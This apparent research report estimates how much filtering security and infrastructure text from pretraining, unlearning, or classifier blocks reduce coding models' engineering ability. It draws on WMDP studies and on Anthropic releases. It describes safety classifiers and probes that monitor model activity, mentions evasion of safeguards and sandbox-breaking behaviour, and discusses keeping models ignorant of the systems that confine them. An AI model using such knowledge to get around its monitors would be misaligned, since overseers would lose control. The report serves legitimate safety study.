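Each filter width has a rough counterpart in biology. The weapons filters resemble the narrow filter, because both target the dangerous part of a larger subject. If the comparison holds, removing attack techniques would have no visible effect on ordinary code and perhaps a small effect on defensive security. The Wikipedia filter that removed only biology resembles the middle filter, and the one that also removed neighbouring subjects resembles the broad filter. By that comparison, the harm to infrastructure skills would be modest with a middle filter and severe with a broad one. The models in the Wikipedia comparison were very small, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

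The results also suggest that the volume of removed text would matter little. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* discarded 8.4% of documents, most of them by mistake, yet general scores fell by at most two points. By the highest estimate, the broad filter would remove 5% of a mixed corpus.

### Where the analogy may fail

The main difference between filtering biology and filtering infrastructure is how often people need the missing knowledge. As an invented example, suppose that one request in 100 requires hazardous biology, and that filtering cuts a model's success on those requests from 80% to 20%. Its overall success rate falls by 0.6 percentage points. Now suppose that half of all engineering tasks require some infrastructure knowledge, and that filtering cuts success on those tasks only from 80% to 70%. The overall rate falls by 5 points. A biology filter can therefore reduce overall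 performance less than an infrastructure filter, even if it does far more damage within its own subject. For the same reason, an average over general tests is a reasonable measure of the effect of filtering biology, but a poor one for infrastructure unless the tests require infrastructure knowledge as often as real work does.

The type of test may also have understated the losses from filtering. All five studies relied on loss, short questions or single predictions, and none tested a model on a long task. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model with the strongest filter kept more than half of its advantage over guessing when questions listed the possible answers, but none of it when they didn't. The tests of general ability were mostly multiple-choice, so they may have missed similar losses. An agent at a command line must produce the exact command without a list of options, often many times in one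 task.

Biology and infrastructure also differ in the labels available, though biology does not always have the advantage. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers that experts had selected as hazardous and 66,360 on general biology, part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Protein databases also record which organism each protein comes from. Infrastructure has no collection of this quality, but file names alone identify Dockerfiles more accurately than the word list identified hazardous biology.

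One argument that filtering would do little harm to a model's coding ability is that a filter never removes everything. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through them. Infrastructure knowledge is scattered in the same way. A tutorial about a game may include the command that starts its server, and a bug report about a calendar may contain 20 lines of logs. Shilov and colleagues filtered Spanish out of a collection of English and Spanish stories and found that the filter lost much of its effect once even a small part of the Spanish slipped through. A coding model might therefore learn a useful amount about containers from pages that a document filter missed.

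Training on permitted material can also restore part of a missing skill. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on only non-viral proteins to predict mutations. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still scored much higher. By analogy, post-training on ordinary programming tasks might repair some, but probably not all, of the damage from an infrastructure filter.

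Scattered fragments of a subject may also teach a model its vocabulary without the substance. When Rathi and Radford asked their document-filtered model how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. The answer is fluent but mixes up the illness with cold weather. The equivalent in software is a Dockerfile that looks right but does not build, though a larger model would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

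Infrastructure text that remains after filtering can preserve the model's engineering skill. This is no problem with the narrow filter, since the developer never meant to remove that text. Leftover text is much less useful when the developer uses the broad filter to keep the model from learning how containers, permissions and logs work, because text that preserves the skill also teaches the model about the systems that confine and monitor it.

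## Removing or adding security knowledge after pretraining

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers who study security knowledge start with a finished model. Some make the model forget the subject, a process called unlearning, and others train it on extra security text. Scores on general tests usually change little in either case, which suggests that security knowledge and general knowledge are only loosely connected. These experiments give weaker evidence about software engineering, because few of them test coding and both methods change a model in ways that pretraining filtering would not.

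### The WMDP cyber questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the question set that most studies of security unlearning use. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity, according to *ICCU* (2026). Random guessing gets about 25% right. Under the usual scoring, described in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a lower WMDP score means better forgetting, and a steady MMLU score means the model has kept its general ability.

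The same 2024 paper introduced RMU, a method that trains a model until hazardous text produces something close to random internal activity. Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered WMDP scores while maintaining general ability in areas such as biology and computer science. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which calls the method CUT, WMDP scores fell to random chance after unlearning.

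Newer methods give similar results. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its parameters. The method cut the cyber score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. On Zephyr-7B and a smaller model, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowered the cyber score more than RMU did and left MMLU slightly higher.

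However, a steady MMLU score is weak reassurance because the test is so broad. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), a project to build security models, lists 14,042 MMLU questions, of which 100 are on computer security. If a model fell from 80% to 25% on those 100 and scored the same on the rest, its overall score would drop by only 0.4 points, less than half of Zephyr-7B's drop.

### Harmless questions in the test

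Some of the cyber questions test ordinary engineering. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, another which shell operator runs a job in the background, and a third which program compresses files.

A model that forgot only the dangerous material should therefore score above 25%. Easley and Farquhar estimated how far above for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that started at 58%. They assumed that it would guess on the 108 dangerous questions and keep its 58% accuracy on the 20 harmless ones:

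(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

This 30% floor is probably too low, since the harmless questions tend to be basic. If the model answered all 20 correctly, the result would be 37%, which is what Gemma scored after Easley and Farquhar's own unlearning method.

The same calculation gives a floor of 27.8% for Zephyr-7B, which scored 43.1% before unlearning. Afterward it scored 26.5%, slightly below the floor. The gap is too small to prove that the model forgot commands such as `chmod`, but the usual scoring would count forgetting them as a success.

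If the sample of 128 was random, between about 10% and 23% of all the cyber questions are harmless by Easley and Farquhar's standard, even though the benchmark was meant to measure hazardous knowledge. A filter trained on similar labels would also treat some harmless material as hazardous.

### Damage caused by the unlearning method

Easley and Farquhar also measured knowledge close to security. They turned the texts that accompany WMDP into questions and answers, some on offensive security and some on general computing, and applied three unlearning methods to the same data. Their own method, LIRA, changes the model's internal representation of a security question to resemble that of a harmless one. Another, gradient difference, raises the loss on unwanted answers while lowering it on harmless ones.

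| Model | Method | WMDP cyber accuracy | Loss on general computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 points | +0.0 | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | −24.0 points | +0.0 | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient difference | −1.1 points | +1.9 | +0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 points | +0.0 | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | −18.7 points | +0.0 | +0.0 points |
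| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient difference | −1.4 points | +1.1 | −1.8 points |

LIRA and RMU removed most of the measurable security knowledge with no visible harm to general computing. This is the best evidence from unlearning that a narrow filter would do little harm to software engineering. But the losses are rounded to one decimal place, so a rise from 2.50 to 2.55 could appear as zero or 0.1. In the earlier worked example, that rise would lower the compute ratio to about 0.82. The computing questions also test knowledge rather than the ability to configure a server.

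Gradient difference did much more harm with the same data. It made the correct words in Gemma's computing answers nearly seven times less probable on average, yet the model's MMLU score rose slightly. Because the harm depended heavily on the method, it is a poor measure of how entangled security and computing are. The result also shows that a model's technical knowledge can be seriously damaged without its MMLU score falling. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) tests looking for such side effects by comparing a model's internal features before and after unlearning.

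Coding ability seems especially easy to damage. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the coding model CodeLlama-7B to memorise 100 code files, then tried to make it forget them with four existing methods. The methods scored about 90% on a measure of forgetting, but the model's coding performance fell by more than 60%. Some of the models refused to write code, repeated line breaks or produced programs with syntax errors.

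Leaving 100 files out of a pretraining corpus of several hundred million could hardly have such an effect, so nearly all of the loss must have come from the unlearning methods, which can disrupt the basic syntax that every program shares. Jiang and colleagues got a better balance by removing only the probability of each unwanted token and redistributing it among the model's other likely choices. They also tested this method on 1,916 examples of insecure code, aiming to stop the model from writing vulnerable programs rather than to keep it ignorant of security.

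### Knowledge that stays hidden

Unlearning can also make the cost of filtering look too small. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA may leave the model with dangerous knowledge that it cannot express but that an attacker who can retrain it could still misuse. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which attacks recovered supposedly forgotten content.

Unlearning may not show how removing security text before pretraining would affect a model's engineering ability, because the original model has already learned from that text. For example, explanations of file permissions might also have helped it understand why programs fail to start. Unlearning might block its answers about permissions but leave that broader understanding in place, while a model pretrained without the explanations might never develop it.

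### Adding security text

The opposite experiment is to give a trained model more security text and see what else improves. If security text also teaches general skills, the model's scores on general tests should rise. Suryanto and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on part of the web text they had collected (described earlier) and about 850 million tokens from hand-picked sources. Ovadia and colleagues started with 8- and 32-billion-parameter models from the same family.

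The table gives average scores before and after. It includes Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's security model, which Suryanto and colleagues tested alongside the Llama model it was built on. The two projects used different tests, so only the changes in score can be compared between them.

| Model | Security tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| RedSage, base model | 80.8 → 84.6 | 70.9 → 69.2 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, base model | 75.4 → 76.9 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
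| RedSage, after post-training | 75.7 → 81.1 | 65.9 → 74.3 |
| MiST-8B, after post-training | 48.6 → 61.7 | 82.5 → 85.8 |
| MiST-32B, after post-training | 54.6 → 63.2 | 89.1 → 90.7 |

The two base models became better at security and slightly worse at everything else. General scores rose only in the models that also went through post-training, where much of the data was not about security. General instructions made up 77% of the tokens in MiST's main fine-tuning stage and 49% of all its training tokens. The general gains are therefore weak evidence about the value of security text.

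Some of those gains are also narrower than the averages suggest. MiST-8B improved by 12.7 points on a set of school science questions, but its changes on the other three general tests nearly cancel out. RedSage's assistant gained 23 points on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending to a passage. The ordinary Qwen3-8B assistant had scored far below its base model on that test, so the gain probably comes more from the test's format than from new knowledge.

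Neither set of general tests includes a coding benchmark. MiST's closest test to programming is PrimeVul, in which a model sees a vulnerable function and its repaired version and gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. MiST-8B scored 14.0% after its first round of fine-tuning, compared with 2.9% for a version that skipped the security-focused stage before fine-tuning. Both scores are below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function. Ovadia and colleagues did not comprehensively test log analysis, help with secure coding, tool use or long agent tasks, where a filter's harm to software engineering would be easiest to see.

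The version that skipped the security-focused stage averaged 57.6% on the security tests, compared with 48.6% for the ordinary Qwen assistant and 62.4% for the version with both stages. About 9 of the 13.8 points gained therefore came without it. The way the text was written also mattered. The security-focused stage used about 940 million tokens that a language model had produced by rewriting a much smaller collection, and these worked better than 2.4 billion tokens of mostly unrewritten security text, the kind a pretraining filter would remove.

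The gain from adding more security text is also a poor measure of the loss from removing it all. Qwen3-8B-Base had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. If 0.6% of them concerned security, as in the web crawl that Suryanto and colleagues classified, that is about 216 billion tokens, some 17 times as many as in RedSage's whole additional training set. The hand-picked sources contained tens of millions of tokens of command-line manuals, yet the base model's accuracy on questions about command-line tools rose only from 85.1% to 85.4%. A model probably learns far more from the first manuals it trains on than Qwen3-8B-Base learned from these.

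### Training without security-relevant problems

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, came closer to a filtering experiment by changing which coding problems they used for fine-tuning. They wanted to teach models to consider security without being reminded. They used a language model to select about 1,300 programming problems whose solutions could contain a security weakness. A second model was told to look for weaknesses as it solved these problems. The researchers then trained the target model on the second model's reasoning and code, but left out the instructions.

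They then repeated the training with two other sets of problems of equal size. One came from the same collection of practical problems but excluded the security-relevant ones, and the other consisted of competition puzzles. The table shows how QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, did on CWEval, which checks whether programs both work and resist attack.

| Problems used in fine-tuning | Programs that work and are secure | Share of working programs that are secure |
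|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Practical, security-relevant | 62.2% | 87.5% |
| Practical, security-relevant excluded | 55.8% | 83.4% |
| Competition puzzles | 45.9% | 65.0% |

Excluding the security-relevant problems preserved most of the improvement in the right-hand column and about half of that in the middle column. The training text still contained plenty of security content, because the solutions in all three sets came from a model instructed to think about security. The pretrained model also already knew about security. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that a model can learn secure habits from ordinary programming. The comparison shows that removing security-relevant tasks does not remove security lessons if the explanations stay in.

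The classifier's definition of security also extends into basic programming. The weakness it flagged most often was uncontrolled recursion, in which a function keeps calling itself without a limit. About 71% of the selected problems were rated easy. A middle filter that used the same definition would discard many beginners' exercises.

Wang and colleagues measured ordinary coding with LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. After training on the security-relevant set, QwQ 32B fell from 59.4% to 52.6% and a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 52.0% to 45.0%, while two other models improved by about two points. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the smaller changes may be noise. Much of QwQ 32B's loss depended on whose solutions it imitated. When it learned from its own solutions to the same security-relevant problems, it lost 3.6 points instead of 6.8, and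 when it learned from a third model's solutions to them, it lost 1.5.

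## Released models with little cyber training or with cyber requests blocked

Some evidence comes from several models that Anthropic released in 2026, which are far more capable than most of those in the experiments above. Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet it programs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time. Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra blocks on risky requests, mainly in security and biology. The blocks barely change its SWE-bench scores but lower its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by 3.7 percentage points. Anthropic does not describe either measure as a pretraining filter, so these results are only indirect evidence of how much removing security text from training data would reduce programming ability.

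### Opus models trained without cyber tasks

Anthropic has tried two ways of limiting security skills in its generally available Opus models. While training Opus 4.7, it experimented with selectively reducing those skills. With Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, it intentionally avoided training on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic attributes any security skill in Opus 5 to general improvement and describes Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, in similar terms.

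The experiment with Opus 4.7 provides little evidence about how the reduction affected the model's software engineering ability, because Anthropic released no version without the reduction for comparison. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's security tests, but a newer model would probably have done better anyway.

Opus 5 is a more useful case because Anthropic tested it on many of the same benchmarks as Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners could use. The table also includes Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the security tests with safeguards off.

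| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.4% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| ProgramBench, fifth session | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
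| CyScenarioBench, simulated multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. The version of OSS-Fuzz that Anthropic uses tests whether a model can find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints, and how far it can exploit that flaw. Anthropic's system cards, which report each model's test results, give different rates for how often Opus 4.8 found a flaw, with 61.5% in the June card and 38.5% in the July card. The two figures add up to 100%, so the July figure may be the share of targets on which the model found nothing.

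Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but produced far fewer full exploits. This may be because finding a flaw requires reading and testing code, as ordinary debugging does, while building an exploit takes more specialised skill. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weaker offensive ability partly to the training that Anthropic avoided. If that is right, developers can limit a model's attack skills without much harm to its programming, as supporters of a narrow filter would predict.

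Other results fit this explanation less well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing one attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. Opus 5 also produced 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks. General improvement can evidently raise attack skill a great deal. Leaving out cyber tasks may therefore reduce engineering ability only slightly, while also improving safety less than a developer hoped.

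### What Opus 5 can show about the cost

Measuring any loss of programming ability directly would require a second Opus 5, trained the same way but with cyber tasks included. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute. Opus 5 came out about six weeks later and costs half as much to use as Fable 5, so the two models probably differ in size and training as well. Those differences could easily hide a loss of a few points.

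SWE-bench Verified is too nearly solved to reveal a small loss, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaves more room to detect one. Anthropic reports Terminal-Bench scores of 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5. The 45% in brackets beside Fable 5's score is presumably for Mythos 5. If so, Opus 5, which had no cyber training, was about seven points ahead of Mythos 5 at command-line work. This suggests that any harm from omitting the training was smaller than the other differences between the models, though it does not mean that the omission helped.

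The comparison is least useful as a guide to pretraining filtering. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 on public internet text and other data, and used several cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification. It does not say that any of these targeted security. The model's security knowledge seems largely intact, since the institute's simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an attacker has to recognise to get through. A model pretrained without security text might not recognise them.

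A developer who filters pretraining data would also have to restrict post-training, and Opus 5 is better evidence about that step. Its results suggest that a developer can leave dedicated cyber tasks out of post-training without losing much software-engineering ability, because the model reached the top of the SWE-bench rankings without them. The results don't extend to a broad filter, because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks but not tasks involving containers, permissions and logs, and an agent this good at the command line presumably practised many of those.

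### How the blocks on Fable 5 work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, so differences in size or training cannot explain a gap between their scores. Anthropic describes a two-stage check on security requests to Fable 5. A small program called a probe monitors Fable 5's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The combined result from the probe and the language model determines whether the conversation is blocked.

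In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to another model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they turn on this fallback.

Besides security requests, Fable 5's classifiers block biology and chemistry requests, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on building frontier AI models. A score for Fable 5 therefore reflects all of these restrictions.

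| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, the fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On SWE-bench, the gaps amount to two or three tasks per run. Blocks would produce these gaps if they sent about 7% of Verified attempts and 3% of Pro attempts to Opus 4.8, and it solved them at its average rate. But gaps this small could also be chance. Either way, security blocks rarely interfere with fixing bugs in a project that is already installed.

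### Terminal-Bench and interrupted trials

The gap is larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, as expected given its security and system administration tasks. Anthropic ran each model five times on each of the 89 tasks, for 445 trials per model. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials (about 93), the classifiers blocked a request and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial.

The 3.7-point gap corresponds to about 16 fewer successful trials. If all of the loss came from the interrupted trials, their success rate fell by about 18 percentage points (3.7 / 0.209).

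That gap is larger than the average scores would predict. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in a random fifth of trials should lower the score by only about 1.1 points, because Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points lower overall. The classifiers may have interrupted tasks on which Opus 4.8 is unusually weak, or changing models partway through a task may have caused failures. Some of the gap may also be noise. If every trial were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.3 points, but the true figure is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks.

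Without fallback, the blocks would have lowered Fable 5's score much more. If the 93 interrupted trials had failed, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1%, even if it had passed every other trial. If it had passed the remaining trials at Mythos 5's average rate, it would have scored about 70%. Fallback may therefore hide most of the damage that the blocks do to terminal work.

There were also more interruptions than security trials. If version 2.1 kept version 2.0's labels, its eight security tasks account for 40 trials, so at least 53 interruptions came in tasks with other labels. Even if the classifiers had also stopped all 45 system administration trials, eight interruptions would remain. The biology classifiers may have caused some interruptions, since the benchmark includes scientific computing, and others may have occurred in tasks that involve training a model.

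This pattern probably reflects how Anthropic tuned the system. The security classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of attack skills. Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and left precision for later. Developers of pretraining filters face the same trade-off between recall and precision.

In a more extreme case, Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5, because the security classifiers block the benchmark's task of reconstructing a program from its compiled form. Programmers have legitimate reasons to do this, for instance when a company has lost the source code of software it still uses. The restriction prevents the model from doing a whole type of engineering work, but it would not change a SWE-bench score.

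Interruptions are much rarer in everyday use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports them in under 5% of sessions on average, less than a quarter of the Terminal-Bench rate. That average presumably includes many conversations unrelated to programming, so it would understate the rate for a system administrator. Terminal-Bench, though, has a larger share of security tasks than most programmers' work does.

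### FrontierBench

The classifiers interrupted Fable 5 even more often on FrontierBench v0.1, the harder successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1. They flagged 42% of its calls (individual requests to the model), spread across 26% of its trials. For Opus 5, which has looser security classifiers, the figures were 5% of calls and 4% of trials. Opus 4.8 was the fallback for both models.

| Model | Score | Calls flagged | Trials affected |
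|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 44.4% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5% | None | None |
| Fable 5 | 33.7% | 42% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | Not stated | Not stated |

If a quarter of the trials contain 42% of the calls, affected trials had on average at least twice as many calls as unaffected ones. Longer trials may have given the classifiers more chances to flag a call. Or, once a conversation contained suspicious material, the classifiers may have kept flagging every later call. In that case, one doubtful step could keep an agent from using the stronger model for the rest of a long task.

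The scores allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose that the interrupted trials succeeded at Opus 4.8's average rate of 18.7%. The uninterrupted trials must then have succeeded about 39% of the time:

(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 39.0

If the interrupted tasks were of average difficulty, the blocks lowered Fable 5's score by about 5 points, roughly half of its gap to Opus 5. The other half would reflect real differences between the models. The assumption of average difficulty, and therefore this split, is doubtful because the classifiers do not interrupt tasks at random.

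Biology could account for many of the flags, because the benchmark emphasizes science and Fable 5 has stricter biology restrictions than Opus 5. Anthropic does not break down the 42% by subject, so the figure does not show what share of engineering work involves security.

The increase from 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench to 26% on FrontierBench is also hard to interpret, because the classifiers may have changed between the two results. The Terminal-Bench result dates from June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to evade the safeguards by one particular method. Anthropic published the FrontierBench figures later that month.

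Results from Opus 5 suggest that more precise classifiers can avoid most of these interruptions. Before its release, Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On FrontierBench, interruptions fell by almost exactly that much, from 26% of trials to 4%. Anthropic let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers do to make their own software safer. It also reduced mistaken blocks on secure coding, fixing known flaws and defensive configuration. Fable 5's classifiers had therefore been blocking some of the everyday security work that a middle filter would affect. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers still catch nearly as many harmful requests.

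### Blocked knowledge and missing knowledge

Blocking a model's cyber requests could harm its software engineering more or less than filtering its training data would. Fable 5 still has all the security knowledge of Mythos 5 and can use it whenever the classifiers aren't triggered. It can add the line for a non-root user when it writes a Dockerfile, and it can recognise the error when a program fails for lack of a permission. A model trained with a middle filter might be unable to do either. In this respect, Fable 5's small losses on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench probably understate how much a middle or broad filter would reduce performance.

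But blocking can also stop work that a filtered model would complete. Once a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 does no more work in that trial, even on steps that have nothing to do with security. A filtered model might do the security step badly, look it up in a manual or find a way around it, but it would then continue with full ability in everything else. For a long task with one minor security step, filtering could therefore reduce performance less than blocking.

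The fallback model is another difference, because Opus 4.8 is strong at programming and has knowledge of security. A company that released only a filtered model would have no comparable fallback. It could keep an unfiltered model for such requests, but people could then try to get from that model whatever had been filtered out of the other one.

### Later models and other developers

Anthropic repeated the pairing in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. The earlier pair differed by only about 3 points on the same benchmark, if the bracketed 45% is the score for Mythos 5.

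The gap did not shrink even though Anthropic had adjusted the classifiers to produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. This may be partly because Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for security requests, and each fallback lowers performance more as the main model improves. But the difference between the two gaps is small enough that it could be noise.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are again one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's apps. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

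Judging from those three percentages, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's earlier blocks in ordinary use were about security. If s is the security share and nearly all the other blocks were about biology, then 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.55, so s is about 0.75. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, and the share on a science-heavy benchmark such as FrontierBench could be much lower.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its safeguards do little harm to its products. Outside tests support some of the overall scores but don't confirm how often the classifiers intervened. Harbor, which maintains the FrontierBench leaderboard, measured 43.3% for Opus 5 and 33.8% for Fable 5, close to Anthropic's own results.

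Anthropic ran only one other developer's model for comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierBench with the same harness. Sol scored 37.5%, which is higher than Fable 5's actual score but slightly below the 39% estimated for Fable 5's uninterrupted trials. Blocks alone may therefore have decided which model ranked higher. Sol attempted the tasks without ever triggering OpenAI's safety classifiers, so how often a security restriction interrupts engineering work depends heavily on what the developer chooses to block, as well as on the work itself.

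## How to run the missing experiment

The missing experiment is to train otherwise identical coding models on corpora filtered more or less broadly, give them all the same post-training, and compare them on engineering work. The training is affordable at small scale. Measuring the result is harder, because small models fail almost every agentic task, agent training inside containers may restore what the filter removed, and the usual benchmarks have too few tasks to detect a loss of two or three points.

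### The models to train

Five corpora are enough for the main comparison.

| Corpus | Removed before training | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Nothing | The baseline |
| Narrow filter | Attack techniques | Cost of losing only attack techniques |
| Middle filter | All security content | Added cost of losing defensive security |
| Broad filter | Security and infrastructure content | Added cost of losing infrastructure |
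| Random control | As many tokens as the broad filter removes, chosen at random | Cost of swapping any text for other text |

Each broader filter also removes everything the narrower ones remove, so the gap between the models trained on the middle and broad filters' data estimates the value of infrastructure content alone.

The developer should replace every removed token, so that all five models train on the same amount of text. Chen and colleagues did this in their weapons study by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool. The developer should replace code with code and web pages with web pages. Otherwise the share of code would fall, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this alone would change the scores. The replacement text must also pass the broad filter, or it would bring back some of the removed material.

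The random control removes code and web pages at random, matching the number of code tokens and the amount of web text that the broad filter removes, and adds the same replacement documents. If the control model matches the unfiltered model and the broad-filter model scores five points lower, removing infrastructure and security content lowers the score by five points more than removing average text. If the control model also scores below the unfiltered model, part of the broad-filter model's loss comes from replacing text, whatever its subject, perhaps because the replacement documents were of lower quality. The control should remove whole files from within projects, because the broad filter also leaves many projects incomplete, and a model may learn less from an incomplete project.

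The developer should train each model three times, with different random starting values and document orders. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this for 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, but stopped the repeat runs early at every size except the largest.

Training takes an estimated six operations per parameter per token, so a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If an H100, a common AI chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that takes about 420 hours. Fifteen such runs, three on each of five corpora, would take about 6,300 chip-hours, less than 1% of the 820,000 that the *DataDecide* experiments used.

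Models that can solve some agentic tasks take far more compute to train. At 8 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens, each run would take about 230,000 chip-hours by the same estimate, and five would take 1.2 million. Branching could cut the total by about two-thirds. The developer would train one model on 6 trillion tokens of broadly filtered text, then continue training five copies, each for 1 trillion tokens on a different corpus. Roland and colleagues tested a similar method alongside GRAM and found that the branched copies performed about as well as separately trained filtered models.

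A weakness of branching is that the "unfiltered" copy would get infrastructure content only in the last seventh of its training, so that part would need seven times the normal concentration to supply the normal amount. Roland and colleagues' specialist subjects made up only about 1% of their text, and a broad filter may remove several times that share. The branched result should be checked against at least one pair of models trained separately from the start.

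### Auditing the filter

A filter that misses much of its target would make the engineering cost look smaller than it is. In the GRAM experiment, models kept most of their specialist ability when filtering missed half the specialist text. People need to read samples of both the removed and the kept documents before training starts.

A random sample of 500 removed documents from each filter width would be enough. If 90% of a sample were on the target subject, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues read flagged samples and found that they matched the intended subject, but this check cannot find documents that the filter missed.

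The number of missed documents is harder to estimate because they are rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random kept documents and find no security content, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Security text makes up about 0.5% of the web by the lower of the earlier estimates, so the filter could have missed a fifth of that text. Reviewers would learn more by reading documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold and by searching the kept text for strings such as `apiVersion`, `chmod` and `EXPOSE`.

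The developer can also check the filter by asking each trained model to complete a port mapping or a permission command, without offering a list of answers. If the broad-filter model does as well as the unfiltered one, the filter has probably failed, and a small difference on engineering tasks would then be weak evidence of how much a working filter harms engineering performance.

### Tests that small models can take

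Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical benchmarks, even in a question-and-answer format, to show whether filtering had worked. Agentic coding is much harder than answering questions, so experiments with small models need easier measures that can still detect the effect of removing infrastructure and security content.

One measure is loss on held-out configuration files, such as Dockerfiles, Kubernetes manifests and Terraform code. The files should be newer than the training corpus, and the developer should discard any that closely resemble a training file, because many public Dockerfiles are near-copies of one another. The developer should also report loss separately for the tokens that determine what a file does, such as port numbers, user names and permission codes, because the average over a whole file can hide errors in them. Measuring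 loss on application code as well would show whether the damage extends beyond infrastructure.

The test files need cleaning too. Rathi and Radford used a language model to remove non-medical documents from their medical test set and medical documents from their other test sets, then removed unrelated tokens from the remaining documents.

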